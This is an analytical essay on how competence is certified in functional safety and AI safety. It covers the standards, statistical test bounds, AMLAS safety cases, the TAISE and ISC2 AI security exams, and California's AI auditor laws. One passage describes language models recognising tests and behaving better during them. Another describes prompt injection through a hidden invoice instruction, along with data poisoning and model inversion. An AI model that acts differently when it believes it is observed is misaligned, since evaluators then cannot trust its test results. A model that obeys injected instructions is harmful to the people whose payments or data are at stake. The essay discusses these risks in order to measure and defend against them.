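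*How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment* (Generowicz, 2013) points out that neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 specifies how to define or assess competence. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) also leaves this to employers. It requires an organisation to run a system that keeps people's competence "commensurate with their responsibilities", and sets further management requirements for each project.

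HSE's *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), a British guide, explains why competence is tied to a role. An engineer who writes good software for a car's engine may not know how a computer-controlled suspension fails. Until she learns, she is not fully competent to write software for one. The guide also includes a fictional assessment of John Smith for work on emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants. Smith presents a sound design for controlling a sequence of operations in a car factory. The assessor credits his method but records that he has no expertise in shutdown systems. If a shortfall is minor, an employer can give someone a very similar role under closer supervision.

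The CISSP gives every employer the same information about its holder, but a competence record of the kind HSE describes covers one person in one role, so a new project may require a new assessment. Condition 12 of British nuclear site licences similarly requires operators to use suitably qualified and experienced people for work that may affect safety.

Railway signalling goes further and certifies individuals for specific kinds of work. Rail Engineer's *Assuring competency* traces the British scheme to the Clapham Junction crash of 1988, in which poor wiring led to a wrong signal. The inquiry recommended independent certification, and the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers (IRSE) has run a licensing scheme since 1994, with more than 50 categories. IRSE's *Licensing* distinguishes, for example, between a maintainer and a fault finder, and each category has its own checklist of skills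 and knowledge. Candidates keep a logbook, and assessors watch them at work and then question them.

Despite its name, the IRSE licence is a certification, because a professional institution grants it rather than a government. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) shows that the scheme meets the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024. Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway, creates demand for the licence, whereas the American software engineering licence never had a comparable customer. Network Rail's 2011 standard, as summarised by GlobalSpec, requires everyone whose work affects the safety of its signals to hold a licence appropriate to that work.

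### TÜV Rheinland's certificate

The FS Engineer certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, is one of the best-known personal credentials in functional safety. TÜV Rheinland's *FS Engineer* lists four conditions: three years' practical experience in functional safety, an engineering degree, attendance at a complete course, and a pass in the examination at the end. In two of the six subjects, an employer's letter can replace the degree. When Generowicz described the scheme in 2013, the course usually took three days, with the examination on the fourth. One course provider, Rockwell Automation, sets the pass mark at 70 per cent in its *Functional Safety for Machinery Engineer Certification*.

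Candidates cannot take the examination without taking the course. According to Generowicz, the course providers write their own examinations, which TÜV Rheinland reviews. The same organisation therefore sells the course and sets the examination, which ISO/IEC 17024 treats as a threat to impartiality.

The certificate lasts five years. For the first renewal, holders send a letter from an employer or customer and a form describing their projects. For the second, they must pass the examination again, and the new certificate lasts ten years. Someone who qualified in 2016 could therefore go until 2026 without another examination. For the higher FS Expert certificate, TÜV Rheinland reviews applicants' documents and interviews them for one to two hours.

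Generowicz, who holds the FS Expert certificate himself, thinks that credentials of this kind are evidence of training and knowledge, "not of competence". An examiner can test whether candidates understand the standards and can calculate the probability that equipment will fail, but cannot practicably test whether they can get a complete set of requirements from a customer, inspect software, or judge how far to trust a published failure rate. Generowicz also reports that multiple systematic failures caused at least 90 per cent of 35 major incidents between 1987 and 2012. Systematic failures come mostly from human error in specifying, designing, installing and operating a system, whereas random failures come from equipment breaking. An examination that tests calculation best is therefore a poor test of whether candidates can avoid the errors behind most of these accidents.

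INERIS's *Certification Reference Framework of Persons in Functional Safety*, which governs a French certification scheme, disclaims responsibility for any accident caused by a certified person's error.

### From hazard to test

Functional safety engineers learn a method that connects every hazard to a requirement and every requirement to a test. Suppose a car brakes automatically when its radar detects an obstacle. The engineers first list the hazards. The car might fail to brake, or it might brake hard on a clear motorway and be hit from behind.

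They then rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means a driver can hardly prevent the harm). *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reproduces ISO 26262's table for turning these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D. Adding the three numbers gives the same results as the table. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals have no level. Sudden braking at motorway speed could score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10.

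Next, the engineers write the safety requirements. One might be that full braking must begin within 0.2 seconds when the radar reports an obstacle less than 20 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. The car covers 2.8 metres in that time and about 12 more while braking, so it would stop about 5 metres short of an obstacle 20 metres away.

The engineers link this requirement to the lines of code that carry it out and to tests with a dummy obstacle. A reviewer can trace any of those lines to its purpose, or the requirement to its tests. As Lohn explains, the designer of such a system decides in advance how the car will respond, so reviewers can check the code against that decision.

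Finally, the engineers need a tolerable failure rate. For hardware, they can calculate the rate from records of how often components break. Software fails because somebody made a mistake, not because it wears out. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) accepts that engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of such systematic failures. It therefore allows them to claim the target rate for a safety function if they have met all the standard's requirements. The claim depends on confidence in the method, from careful specification to review and testing.

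### The same steps with a neural network

Now suppose the car has a camera and a neural network that recognises pedestrians. The most serious hazard no longer requires a fault, because the network can fail to recognise a man carrying a mattress even when the camera, the computer and the program all work as built. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing has broken, so it does not address this hazard. The engineers can write down "the car hits a pedestrian it did not recognise", but they cannot list all the circumstances in which that would happen.

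Nobody has defined "pedestrian" precisely enough for a programmer to implement the requirement "Recognise every pedestrian within 40 metres". A child in a dinosaur costume is a pedestrian, as is a worker half out of a manhole, but a life-size photograph on the side of a bus is not. Engineers could add such cases for years without finishing. Instead, the company collects millions of images and pays people to mark the pedestrians. The marked images become the real specification, and if none of them shows a man carrying a mattress, the specification has a gap that no reviewer can find by reading the written requirement.

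Tracing also fails, because the network has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and no group of them is dedicated to recognising wheelchair users. If the network misses wheelchair users in tests, the team adds images of wheelchairs and retrains it. Retraining can change every weight, so the network may stop recognising some cyclists it used to detect.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety for a neural network than for conventional code. The radar program handles every obstacle at 19 metres with the same few lines, so an engineer who has read them and run a handful of tests can be confident about the obstacles that weren't tested. A network may recognise a woman in a red coat and miss her in a grey one, and nobody can rule this out by reading the weights. Engineers have lost most of their reasons for trusting the method, so they have to rely much more on counting failures.

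### How many clean trials

Let p be the probability that the network fails in one trial. The probability that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300,000 trials without a failure, the bound is one failure in 100,000, which is the lowest failure rate that IEC 61508 allows anyone to claim for a single system that acts only occasionally. One failure during the trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would need about 470,000 trials to make the same claim.

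The next table applies the rule to IEC 61508's four safety integrity levels, using the approximate maximum failure rates that Lohn gives. Rates per use are for systems that act occasionally, and rates per hour are for systems that act often or continuously.

| Level | Failures per use | Clean uses needed | Failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
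| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years to support a claim, by testing alone, that it meets the hourly failure rate for level 4. Lohn warns that treating the levels as simple failure rates oversimplifies the standards, but thinks AI designers need a rough idea of the gap between those rates and their systems' performance. In 2020 the best image classifiers still got more than one image in 100 wrong on a standard test. A system that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997 per cent to fail only once in 1,000 hours. This comparison is harsh, because a car that misses a pedestrian in one image may detect them in the next, a tenth of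 a second later.

The same overlap between images makes many large test counts misleading. At ten images a second, 300,000 images are 8 hours and 20 minutes of film. If the film shows 400 different pedestrians, the engineers have closer to 400 independent trials, and the bound is 3/400, or about one pedestrian in 130.

The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of test questions on a subject that accounts for one in 1,000 of its users' questions. Harmful answers on that subject then make up 0.02 × 0.001 of all its answers, or 2 in 100,000. If users start asking about the subject ten times as often, the rate rises tenfold although the model is the same. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of weighting. Its review of 210 sets of AI safety tests found that 79 per cent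 relied mainly or solely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. It also found that 81 per cent tested only risks that the designers had already defined, so a run without failures on those tests puts no upper limit on the failure rate from other risks.

Engineers can also ruin a good sample by using it twice. If a network fails four of 300,000 trials, they may retrain it on those four cases and run the same trials again. A second run without failures proves little, because they have fitted the network to the test.

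### Models that change or recognise a test

The calculation applies to one fixed model, so strictly the count returns to zero whenever the developer changes the weights. With ordinary software, engineers can often show that a change affects only one part and repeat only the tests for that part, but they can rarely do this with a neural network. Streets also change, and a network trained before electric scooters became common may have had no training examples of people riding them.

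The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in a trial as it would in use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and made the engines run cleaner during them. Engineers had to program that behaviour, but a language model can learn to recognise tests and act differently in them without anyone intending it. Its training text describes how people test AI models, and many tests look artificial, with invented companies and unusually tidy files. Some models have written in their reasoning that they are probably being tested.

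If a model recognises nine trials in ten as tests and behaves better in them, only 30,000 of the 300,000 clean trials are evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The bound is then one failure in 10,000, ten times worse than the engineers thought. They don't know what proportion of trials the model really recognises, and more trials of the same kind won't reveal it. They need other evidence, such as trials built from real conversations, monitoring after release, or studies of the model's internal activity.

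A pedestrian detector can have a milder form of the problem, although it does not suspect anything. If a company always tests with the same make of dummy, the network may have learned to recognise that dummy rather than pedestrians.

### New standards and the skills they demand

ISO 21448 (2022) addresses hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which means avoiding harm that a road vehicle causes because its design is inadequate for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers applying the standard look for triggering conditions, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, and try to reduce both the known dangerous scenarios and the unknown ones. Engineers trained to check a list of requirements have to learn to search for what is missing from it and to decide when they have searched enough.

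ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in all kinds of safety-related systems. Engineers use it to judge whether existing methods are adequate for an AI component, whether they can identify additional methods to fill the gap, or whether no known methods are adequate. As a technical report, it contains no binding requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose first part was a committee draft in 2026.

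One option is to surround a network with simpler systems, but an engineer then has to understand how failures coincide. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. But suppose all the misses happen in heavy rain, during 1 per cent of encounters. Each device then misses one person in ten in the rain, and if their failures are otherwise unrelated, both miss one in 100. Overall, both miss one person in 10,000, a hundred times the rate for fully unrelated failures.

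For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for AI components and for the data that developers use to train and test them. An engineer has to specify a dataset as carefully as a brake pipe, including how many examples of wheelchair users at dusk it should contain and how accurately annotators must label them. Few engineers who trained on hardware or conventional code have done this.

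UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to make a safety case, which is an argument that the vehicle is safe enough. They must also choose measurements that would show after release if an assumption in the argument was wrong. The standard doesn't prescribe a road test that the vehicle must pass. An independent assessor then looks for flaws in the argument. Under the IET's *Competency framework for independent safety assessors*, such assessors should have technical skill and show that they can make and communicate judgements about safety.

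### Building a safety case with AMLAS

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the pedestrian braking system is acceptably safe on city streets at up to 50 km/h". Engineers break this into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. They also record their assumptions, such as that the camera lens is clean. The University of York's 2021 method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), divides the work for a machine learning component into six stages, each of which produces evidence and part of the argument.

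| Stage | Work on the pedestrian detector | A weakness that a reviewer might find |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | State which streets and speeds the case covers, and what the braking software needs from the network | The car cannot detect that it has left those streets |
| Safety requirements | Set how accurately the network must locate people, and in what weather, light and postures | Nobody can justify the list of postures |
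| Data | Collect relevant, complete, accurate and balanced images | Very few show wheelchair users at dusk |
| Learning | Train the network and record the reasons for each choice | The team chose the best average result, which hid poor results for children |
| Verification | Have other people test the network on images its developers never saw | The images come from the same two cities as the training data |
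| Deployment | Fit the network in the car and record its errors in use | Next year's car has a different camera |

If the verification team reports no misses in 30,000 independent encounters, that supports an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the miss rate, but only for the two cities in the sample. A safety case that covers every city in Europe needs a further step, perhaps a comparison of street layouts, clothing and weather. The reviewer has to notice that this step is missing, and one who only checks that each claim has a document attached would pass the case.

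AMLAS still requires engineers to define what the network must do, but they must also justify the definition and look for its gaps. The University of York wrote the method for models that learn from labelled examples before release. It suits a pedestrian detector much better than a general chatbot, because the first stage requires developers to list what people will use the system for, and a chatbot's developer cannot do that.

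### When an AI model writes the hazard list

Safety engineers have also begun to use language models in their own work, for example to draft lists of hazards. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that this can make the work worse. The argument starts from five dimensions of safety competence:

- knowledge of the technical domain
- knowledge of the standards
- operational experience of how systems really fail
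- understanding of the context in which people will use the system
- judgement about how likely and how serious a harm is

A specialist may know ISO 26262 by heart without understanding a car's controls well enough to foresee a new kind of failure. Context matters because the same unexpected movement of a robot's arm may be a minor problem in a supervised factory but a critical one in the home of someone with dementia. The five dimensions are a useful way to think about the job, but Siddique supports them only with argument and reports no data showing that they are separate abilities.

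The paper's title refers to the hazards that an engineer overlooks after reading a model's list first. Siddique describes four causes. The engineer thinks within the model's categories, spends most of the time checking its entries, doubts any hazard it did not mention, and gets less time because managers have seen how fast it works. Siddique gives these causes the values 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 and multiplies them, which leaves the engineer with about 10 per cent of her usual ability to find hazards that the model missed. If the model finds 65 per cent of all hazards and an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent, together they find

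0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

or 68 per cent. An engineer who first works alone and then asks the model for gaps finds 90 per cent, by a similar calculation.

All these percentages are theoretical. Siddique calls the values illustrative and says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The value of 0.3 is also based on the assumption that someone who spends 30 per cent of her effort searching finds only 30 per cent as much, but people probably find more in the first hour of a search than in the last.

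The comparison also unfairly favours working alone first, because the formula for that arrangement leaves out time pressure, which Siddique says affects it too. Applying the same 40 per cent cut in time lowers the result from 90 to about 67 per cent, no better than reading the model's list first. Siddique also miscalculates the share of hazards the model must find for reading its list first to do no harm, giving 74 per cent when the paper's own equation gives 84.

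The measured results come from other researchers, whom Siddique cites. In one study from 2023, 64 per cent of a language model's responses in a hazard analysis contained useful information. In another, from 2024, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 identified. Newer models may do better. A field experiment with 758 management consultants found that AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. That supports the general worry, but the experiment did not study safety engineers or compare Siddique's ways of working.

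Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each arrangement. An assessor who receives a finished hazard table has to ask whether an engineer or a model wrote the first draft, because the table doesn't show it.

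## The AI security, governance and safety examinations of 2026

Employers who want evidence that someone can manage the risks of AI systems can already choose from several examinations, one of which has "AI safety" in its title. Most come from organisations that first became known for information security, privacy or auditing, and the content of the examinations reflects that background.

### The Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate

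The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for cloud computing, launched the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) certificate with Northeastern University in October 2025. According to the alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*, candidates take a ten-module course and then a two-hour examination of 60 multiple-choice questions, six on each module. They need no experience or earlier qualification. The $795 price covers the course and two attempts at the examination within two years.

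The pass mark is 80 per cent, or 48 correct answers. How demanding that is depends on how hard the questions are. The alliance mentions no separate pass mark for each module, so a candidate could apparently miss every question on two modules, 12 in all, and still pass.

The second attempt also makes the standard easier to meet. Imagine a candidate who would answer 75 per cent of such questions correctly on average, which is below the standard. If her chance is the same on every question, she has about a 23 per cent chance of reaching 48 in one attempt, because luck matters on a test of this length. Her chance of passing at least once in two attempts is

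1 − (1 − 0.23)² ≈ 0.41

or 41 per cent, even if she learns nothing in between. Many examinations allow unlimited attempts over the years, so TAISE is not unusual in this. A longer examination would let fewer such candidates through.

The alliance sells the examination only with the course, although people can take the examinations for its other certificates without one. Its page for TAISE mentions no renewal or continuing duties. TAISE is therefore a certificate of completion, and the alliance calls it a certificate on that page but a certification elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) called TAISE a "professional certification" when it announced a new foundation for AI security and safety. A week later, on winning a trade award for the best professional certification programme, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) described TAISE as the world's first comprehensive, research-backed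 "AI safety certification program". An employer who knows TAISE only from the award could easily expect more than a course and its final test.

The course starts with an introduction to AI and two modules on generative AI. Later modules cover ethics, threats, governance, cloud security and privacy. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends the certificate to people who lead the adoption of AI, build governance frameworks, protect personal data, manage AI risks or secure AI systems. A privacy officer who has to approve a company's first chatbot would probably learn a good deal from it. The list doesn't include people who design tests of a model's behavior or review arguments that a model is safe enough to release, though both tasks are central to an AI safety engineer's work.

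### A draft for people who work with AI agents

On 27 March 2026 the alliance published a draft body of knowledge for an agentic track, a version of the credential covering AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The draft proposed an examination of 120 questions, twice as many as the existing one, in seven weighted domains. Candidates would also have to complete laboratory work, and holders would need 40 education credits every three years, a third of what ISC2 requires of CISSP holders.

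These proposals would bring TAISE closer to a certification. Holders could lose the credential if they failed to earn the required credits. In a laboratory, a candidate might have to give an agent access to a company's calendar but not its payroll, and then show that the restriction holds. Multiple-choice questions can test whether candidates know that access should be restricted, but not whether they can restrict it effectively. The value of the laboratory work would depend on who marked it and whether candidates could fail.

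The alliance does not seem to have adopted the draft quickly. In late May 2026 its page for TAISE listed the same ten modules and no agentic track.

IT Brief New Zealand reports that the alliance's new foundation also plans a "TAISE-Agent Certification", which would assess the agents themselves through behavioural evaluations and trust profiles. The similar name adds to the confusion, because a firm could advertise a TAISE-certified agent without employing anyone who holds the certificate, or employ certificate holders while selling an uncertified agent.

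### AI in ISC2's existing examinations

ISC2 has taken two approaches to AI. It has added the subject to its existing examinations, and it is developing a separate one.

The first approach treats AI as part of ordinary security work. In an interview that ISC2 published, two of its examination managers compared AI with risk management and ethics, which come up in most security jobs and so belong in every examination. ISC2 says its AI guidance, first issued in April 2026, now links AI topics to about 200 tasks across its nine certifications. The topics include AI governance, data integrity, model security and prompt writing. The April version goes through the certifications one at a time and gives the CISSP three pages.

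The later version expands the part on Certified in Cybersecurity, the entry-level examination. Since 1 September 2026, its candidates have needed some knowledge of AI in all five domains. For example, they should recognise an AI-written phishing message and know how security teams use AI to detect attacks.

With this guidance, candidates know what to study, and employers can see that the older credentials cover AI. But a list of 200 tasks doesn't determine how many questions about AI a candidate will face. Someone could pass the CISSP after answering only a few, and an employer couldn't tell, because successful candidates don't receive a score.

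### A new examination in the making

In July 2026 ISC2 decided that its existing examinations were not enough and that AI security needed a new one. Casey Marks, its chief operating officer, argued in Network World's *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification* that AI had "fundamentally changed the cybersecurity practice itself". He expects basic knowledge of AI security to become normal in every security job, while a smaller group specialises in subjects such as attacks on models and the flow of data into them. The new examination would be for these specialists, and the existing ones would serve everyone else.

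ISC2's examination managers were more tentative, describing the project as an exploration of whether the profession needs a deeper, specialised credential and speaking of the certification "if it moves forward". A certifying body should ask this question, because ISO/IEC 17024 recognises that certification is not always the best form of qualification, but it is harder to answer no after announcing the product.

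ISC2 (2026) invited security professionals, whether or not they were members, to answer job task analysis surveys, write questions in workshops, help develop the examination and take a pilot version. By August more than 5,000 people had volunteered. About 10,000 had contributed to the surveys by 26 October, when ISC2 announced the examination's six domains at its congress in Denver. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the certification did not yet have a name.

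Ten thousand participants is a large number for such a survey; the analysis behind the American software engineering licence had 323 replies. Neither group was a random sample. If both had been, and half of each had called a task important, the margin of error would have been about one percentage point for 10,000 people and more than five for 323. ISC2's participants volunteered, probably because they already cared about AI security or hoped to earn the credential, and a larger number of volunteers does not correct for the resulting bias.

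ISC2 surveyed security professionals, who can report which AI tasks take up their time, such as limiting an agent's access to a database. Few of them are likely to design tests for dangerous abilities or study a model's internal activity, so those tasks would rank low in a survey of their work even if they were essential to safety elsewhere. This is reasonable for a security certification, but the six domains can't be taken as a complete list of what makes AI systems safe.

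AI security jobs are still changing. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026), ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, says that banks and hospitals still describe these jobs very differently. ISC2 has formed a coalition of employers, standards bodies and others to write toolkits for describing and filling them. Beale expects the certification to go on sale in the first quarter of 2027, perhaps as early as January, and hopes to have the first toolkits by spring, so ISC2 may examine people for a job before employers agree on what it is. He expects the certification to help define the new roles, much as supporters of software licensing once hoped that writing an examination would organise their field.

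### What the pilot can find out

ISC2 sought 3,000 volunteers for a pilot in December 2026. In Marks's words, ISC2 wants evidence on whether the examination measures competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly".

A large pilot is a good way to find bad questions. In an example with invented numbers, psychometricians rank the 3,000 candidates by total score and compare the top thousand with the bottom thousand on three questions.

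| Question | Strongest third correct | Weakest third correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to limit an AI agent's access to files | 82% | 45% | +37 points |
| The meaning of a common abbreviation | 93% | 91% | +2 points |
| The best defence against hidden instructions | 31% | 52% | −21 points |

The first question separates strong candidates from weak ones and should stay. The second adds almost nothing. On the third, the strongest candidates did worse than weaker ones. The question writers may have marked the wrong answer as correct, or the answer may have been right when they wrote it but wrong six months later, after specialists had learned of a better attack. Because the field moves so fast, it will often be worth checking whether the answer is out of date.

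The number of candidates also matters because they may not all answer the same questions. If ISC2 had 600 questions to try out and gave each candidate 150, about 750 people would answer each question. The margin of error on a question's difficulty would then be at most 3.6 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes.

A pilot of this kind compares the questions with one another, so it provides better evidence of reliability than of validity. ISC2 could learn more by recruiting volunteers already known to be skilled from other evidence, such as specialists who have found serious weaknesses in real AI products, and checking whether they did better than ordinary security staff. Even then, it would have no evidence that certified people prevent more incidents. That would take records like those researchers used to compare doctors' scores with their patients' deaths.

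### Who may hold the new credential

Candidates for the ISC2 certification need at least four years of paid, full-time experience in cybersecurity or AI. Two of those years must be in cybersecurity, and candidates also need one year in at least two of the examination's domains. An active CISSP or any of five other ISC2 credentials can replace the whole requirement.

Someone who has trained language models at an AI company for six years but has never worked in security cannot qualify, however well he understands the systems he would protect. An applicant who has held a CISSP since 2015 and has worked on building security and disaster recovery needs no experience with AI. Her examination result is then the only evidence that she can secure an AI system, whereas most other candidates also have a record of relevant work.

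The exemption assumes that security is the foundation and that a good security specialist can learn AI from study. This has some merit, since old rules about access and suppliers still apply to a server that runs a model. But ISC2 created a separate examination on the grounds that AI had changed the practice of security, so a credential earned before that change is an odd substitute for experience gained since. ISC2 could have required CISSP holders to show the year of experience in the new domains and waived the rest.

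Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reports that ISC2 hopes to attract people with some cybersecurity experience as well as AI professionals who increasingly need it. The two-year rule will exclude many of those AI professionals.

Commercial interests also need scrutiny. ISC2 (2026) launched an AI Security Academy on 16 November, after recruiting volunteers for the pilot but before running it. It already offers an AI security certificate, so it will soon have both a certificate and a certification in AI security, and recruiters will need to know the difference. Because ISC2 owns both the training and the examination, it will have to control the conflict of interest under ISO/IEC 17024.

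### Governance, auditing and other security examinations

The IAPP, an association for specialists in privacy and AI governance, examines candidates for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential. Since February 2025, the examination has covered four domains: the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, the governance of development, and the governance of deployment and use.

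Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that reads chest X-rays. An AIGP holder should be able to ask whether the supplier obtained its training images lawfully, what legal duties the hospital has, and who will be accountable for a missed tumour. She also has to make sure somebody tests the software before doctors rely on it. Designing that test takes a different skill, as does noticing that the supplier tried the software only on patients much younger than the hospital's.

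ISACA, an association that began with computer systems auditors, offers two advanced AI credentials. According to ISACA, the Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) is for security managers and builds on the practices in the CISSP and ISACA's management certification, the CISM. The Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) is for auditors.

CompTIA, which certifies many people starting careers in information technology, launched its SecAI+ security examination on 17 February 2026, according to *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026). The guide also covers three examinations from GIAC, another security certifier, and includes the AIGP among the best AI security certifications, although its subject is governance. The boundaries between these fields are evidently unclear even to people who advise candidates.

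EXIN, a Dutch examination body, launched its AI Security Professional certification in September and requires no experience of candidates. EXIN (2026) based the examination on the OWASP AI Exchange, a free body of knowledge written by more than 165 practitioners. This was quicker than ISC2's approach of surveying thousands of people to find out what to examine. The Exchange's founder, Rob van der Veer, also wrote the courseware.

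Basing the examination on an existing text saves time and lets anyone read what it covers without paying for a course. But the contributors chose what was worth writing down, and their choices may not match the tasks that matter most in the job. EXIN says that the certification "proves that an individual can do both halves of the job", meaning recognising attacks and governing the use of AI. Because the examination doesn't require experience, it can show that people know about both but not prove that they can do them.

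### Counting the topics

The count below roughly compares the content of three examinations, using their published headings. TAISE has six questions on each module. Infosecurity Magazine's report on the ISC2 pilot gives no weights for the pilot's six domains, so the count weights them equally, as it does the AIGP's four domains.

Each heading's share is divided equally among the subjects it names. For example, "Introduction to AI Security and Safety" contributes three questions to attackers and three to unintended behaviour. A word that could refer to one of the main subjects of AI safety engineering is counted under that subject. "Safety" counts as unintended behaviour, "testing" as the soundness of evaluations, and "explainability" as model internals, even though a course may use "explainability" only to mean giving customers a reason for a decision.

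| Examination | Heading | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| TAISE | Introduction to AI | General |
| TAISE | Generative AI Architecture and Design | General |
| TAISE | Generative AI Use Cases and Applications | General |
| TAISE | Ethics, Transparency, and Explainability in AI | Two thirds law and management, one third model internals |
| TAISE | AI Model Lifecycle and Threat Taxonomy | Half general, half attackers |
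| TAISE | Model Governance, Risk Management, and Compliance | Law and management |
| TAISE | Introduction to AI Security and Safety | Half attackers, half unintended behaviour |
| TAISE | Cloud and AI Security | Attackers |
| TAISE | Data Security and Privacy | Half attackers, half law and management |
| TAISE | Continuous Learning and Adaption | General |
| ISC2 pilot | AI concepts and security fundamentals | Half general, half attackers |
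| ISC2 pilot | AI governance, ethics, risk and compliance | Law and management |
| ISC2 pilot | AI data management, privacy and model security | Two thirds law and management, one third attackers |
| ISC2 pilot | Secure AI architecture, engineering and identity and access management | Attackers |
| ISC2 pilot | Secure AI operations and incident response | Attackers |
| ISC2 pilot | AI threats, testing and lifecycle management | One third each: attackers, evaluations, general |
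| AIGP | All four domains | Law and management |

Adding up the shares gives these totals, rounded to whole percentages.

| Subject | TAISE | ISC2 pilot | AIGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of AI | 45% | 14% | 0% |
| Attackers and technical security | 25% | 53% | 0% |
| Law, ethics and management | 22% | 28% | 100% |
| A model's own unintended behaviour | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Soundness of evaluations | 0% | 6% | 0% |
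| Model internals | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety cases | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The four safety subjects together make up at most 5 of TAISE's 60 questions and about 6 per cent of the ISC2 pilot. Attackers, law and management make up nearly half of TAISE and about four fifths of the pilot. TAISE has the most safety content by this count, but far more of the exam is about what AI is.

Headings are only a rough guide to what an exam covers, because question writers can fit many topics under each one. A question about incident response, for example, might concern a model that deleted a customer's files without any attacker being involved. The AIGP's two domains on development and deployment cover testing, although their headings do not mention it.

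Even on a generous count, most of the ISC2 pilot and TAISE examinations would be about something other than safety. If every ISC2 question on "risk" and "incident response" were about unintended behaviour, the safety subjects would make up about 18 per cent of the pilot. If the same were true of TAISE's questions on "risk management" and its whole module on continuous learning, which might deal with models that change after release, they would make up 13 of its 60 questions, or 22 per cent. These assumptions are implausible. No heading in any of the three examinations names safety cases.

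### Why the issuers chose these subjects

The issuers have a good argument for these priorities. Far more organisations use AI models than build them. A bank that rents a model from an AI company cannot retrain it or inspect its weights, but it can decide which accounts the model may open, what data it may read and who must approve its actions. Security and governance specialists already know how to manage these controls.

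They also face attacks the older examinations barely cover. Marks says that security teams have significant gaps in their knowledge of three of these. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a line in an invoice to approve the payment. In data poisoning, the attacker adds misleading examples to a model's training data. In model inversion, the attacker questions a model until its answers reveal private information from that data. An employer whose staff have never heard of prompt injection would be unwise to start with a course on model internals.

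Regulation strengthens the argument, and organisations are also trying to follow new governance frameworks, such as the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. EXIN warns that poor AI security leads to repair costs, lost contracts and reduced trust, and says that boards are approving investments in AI that they "cannot yet staff with confidence". EXIN and the other providers sell examinations, so they have an interest in describing a shortage of qualified people, but the attacks and laws they describe are real.

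The argument is weaker when it implies that organisations deploying AI can leave a model's mistakes to the company that built it. The builder tests a general model and cannot foresee every use. If a shop connects the model to its refund system, only the shop can test how often the model pays refunds that break the shop's rules. A security specialist can restrict the model's access and cap each refund at £50, but somebody still has to find out whether the model pays one improper refund in 10,000 or one in ten.

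Nearly all the security professionals in ISC2's 2026 survey on AI were concerned that errors or failures could spread rapidly across systems if nobody checked them.

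## Who may audit an AI system: the rules in California and the British plan

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on outside auditors of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of organisations whose expertise the state has checked. Mondaq describes California as the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry can't be expected to simply assess its own work.

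### Which audits AB 1405 covers

The register covers only some tests of AI systems. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, defines a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems "that are necessary for compliance with state law". SB 53, an earlier Californian law, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An outside check of whether a developer does so should therefore count as a covered audit.

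Testers don't seem to need registration if the client only wants the information and no state law depends on it. For example, a shop might pay someone to measure how often its AI agent grants improper refunds, or a developer might commission a test of whether a new model can help people break into computer networks. Much of an AI safety engineer's work could therefore stay outside the register.

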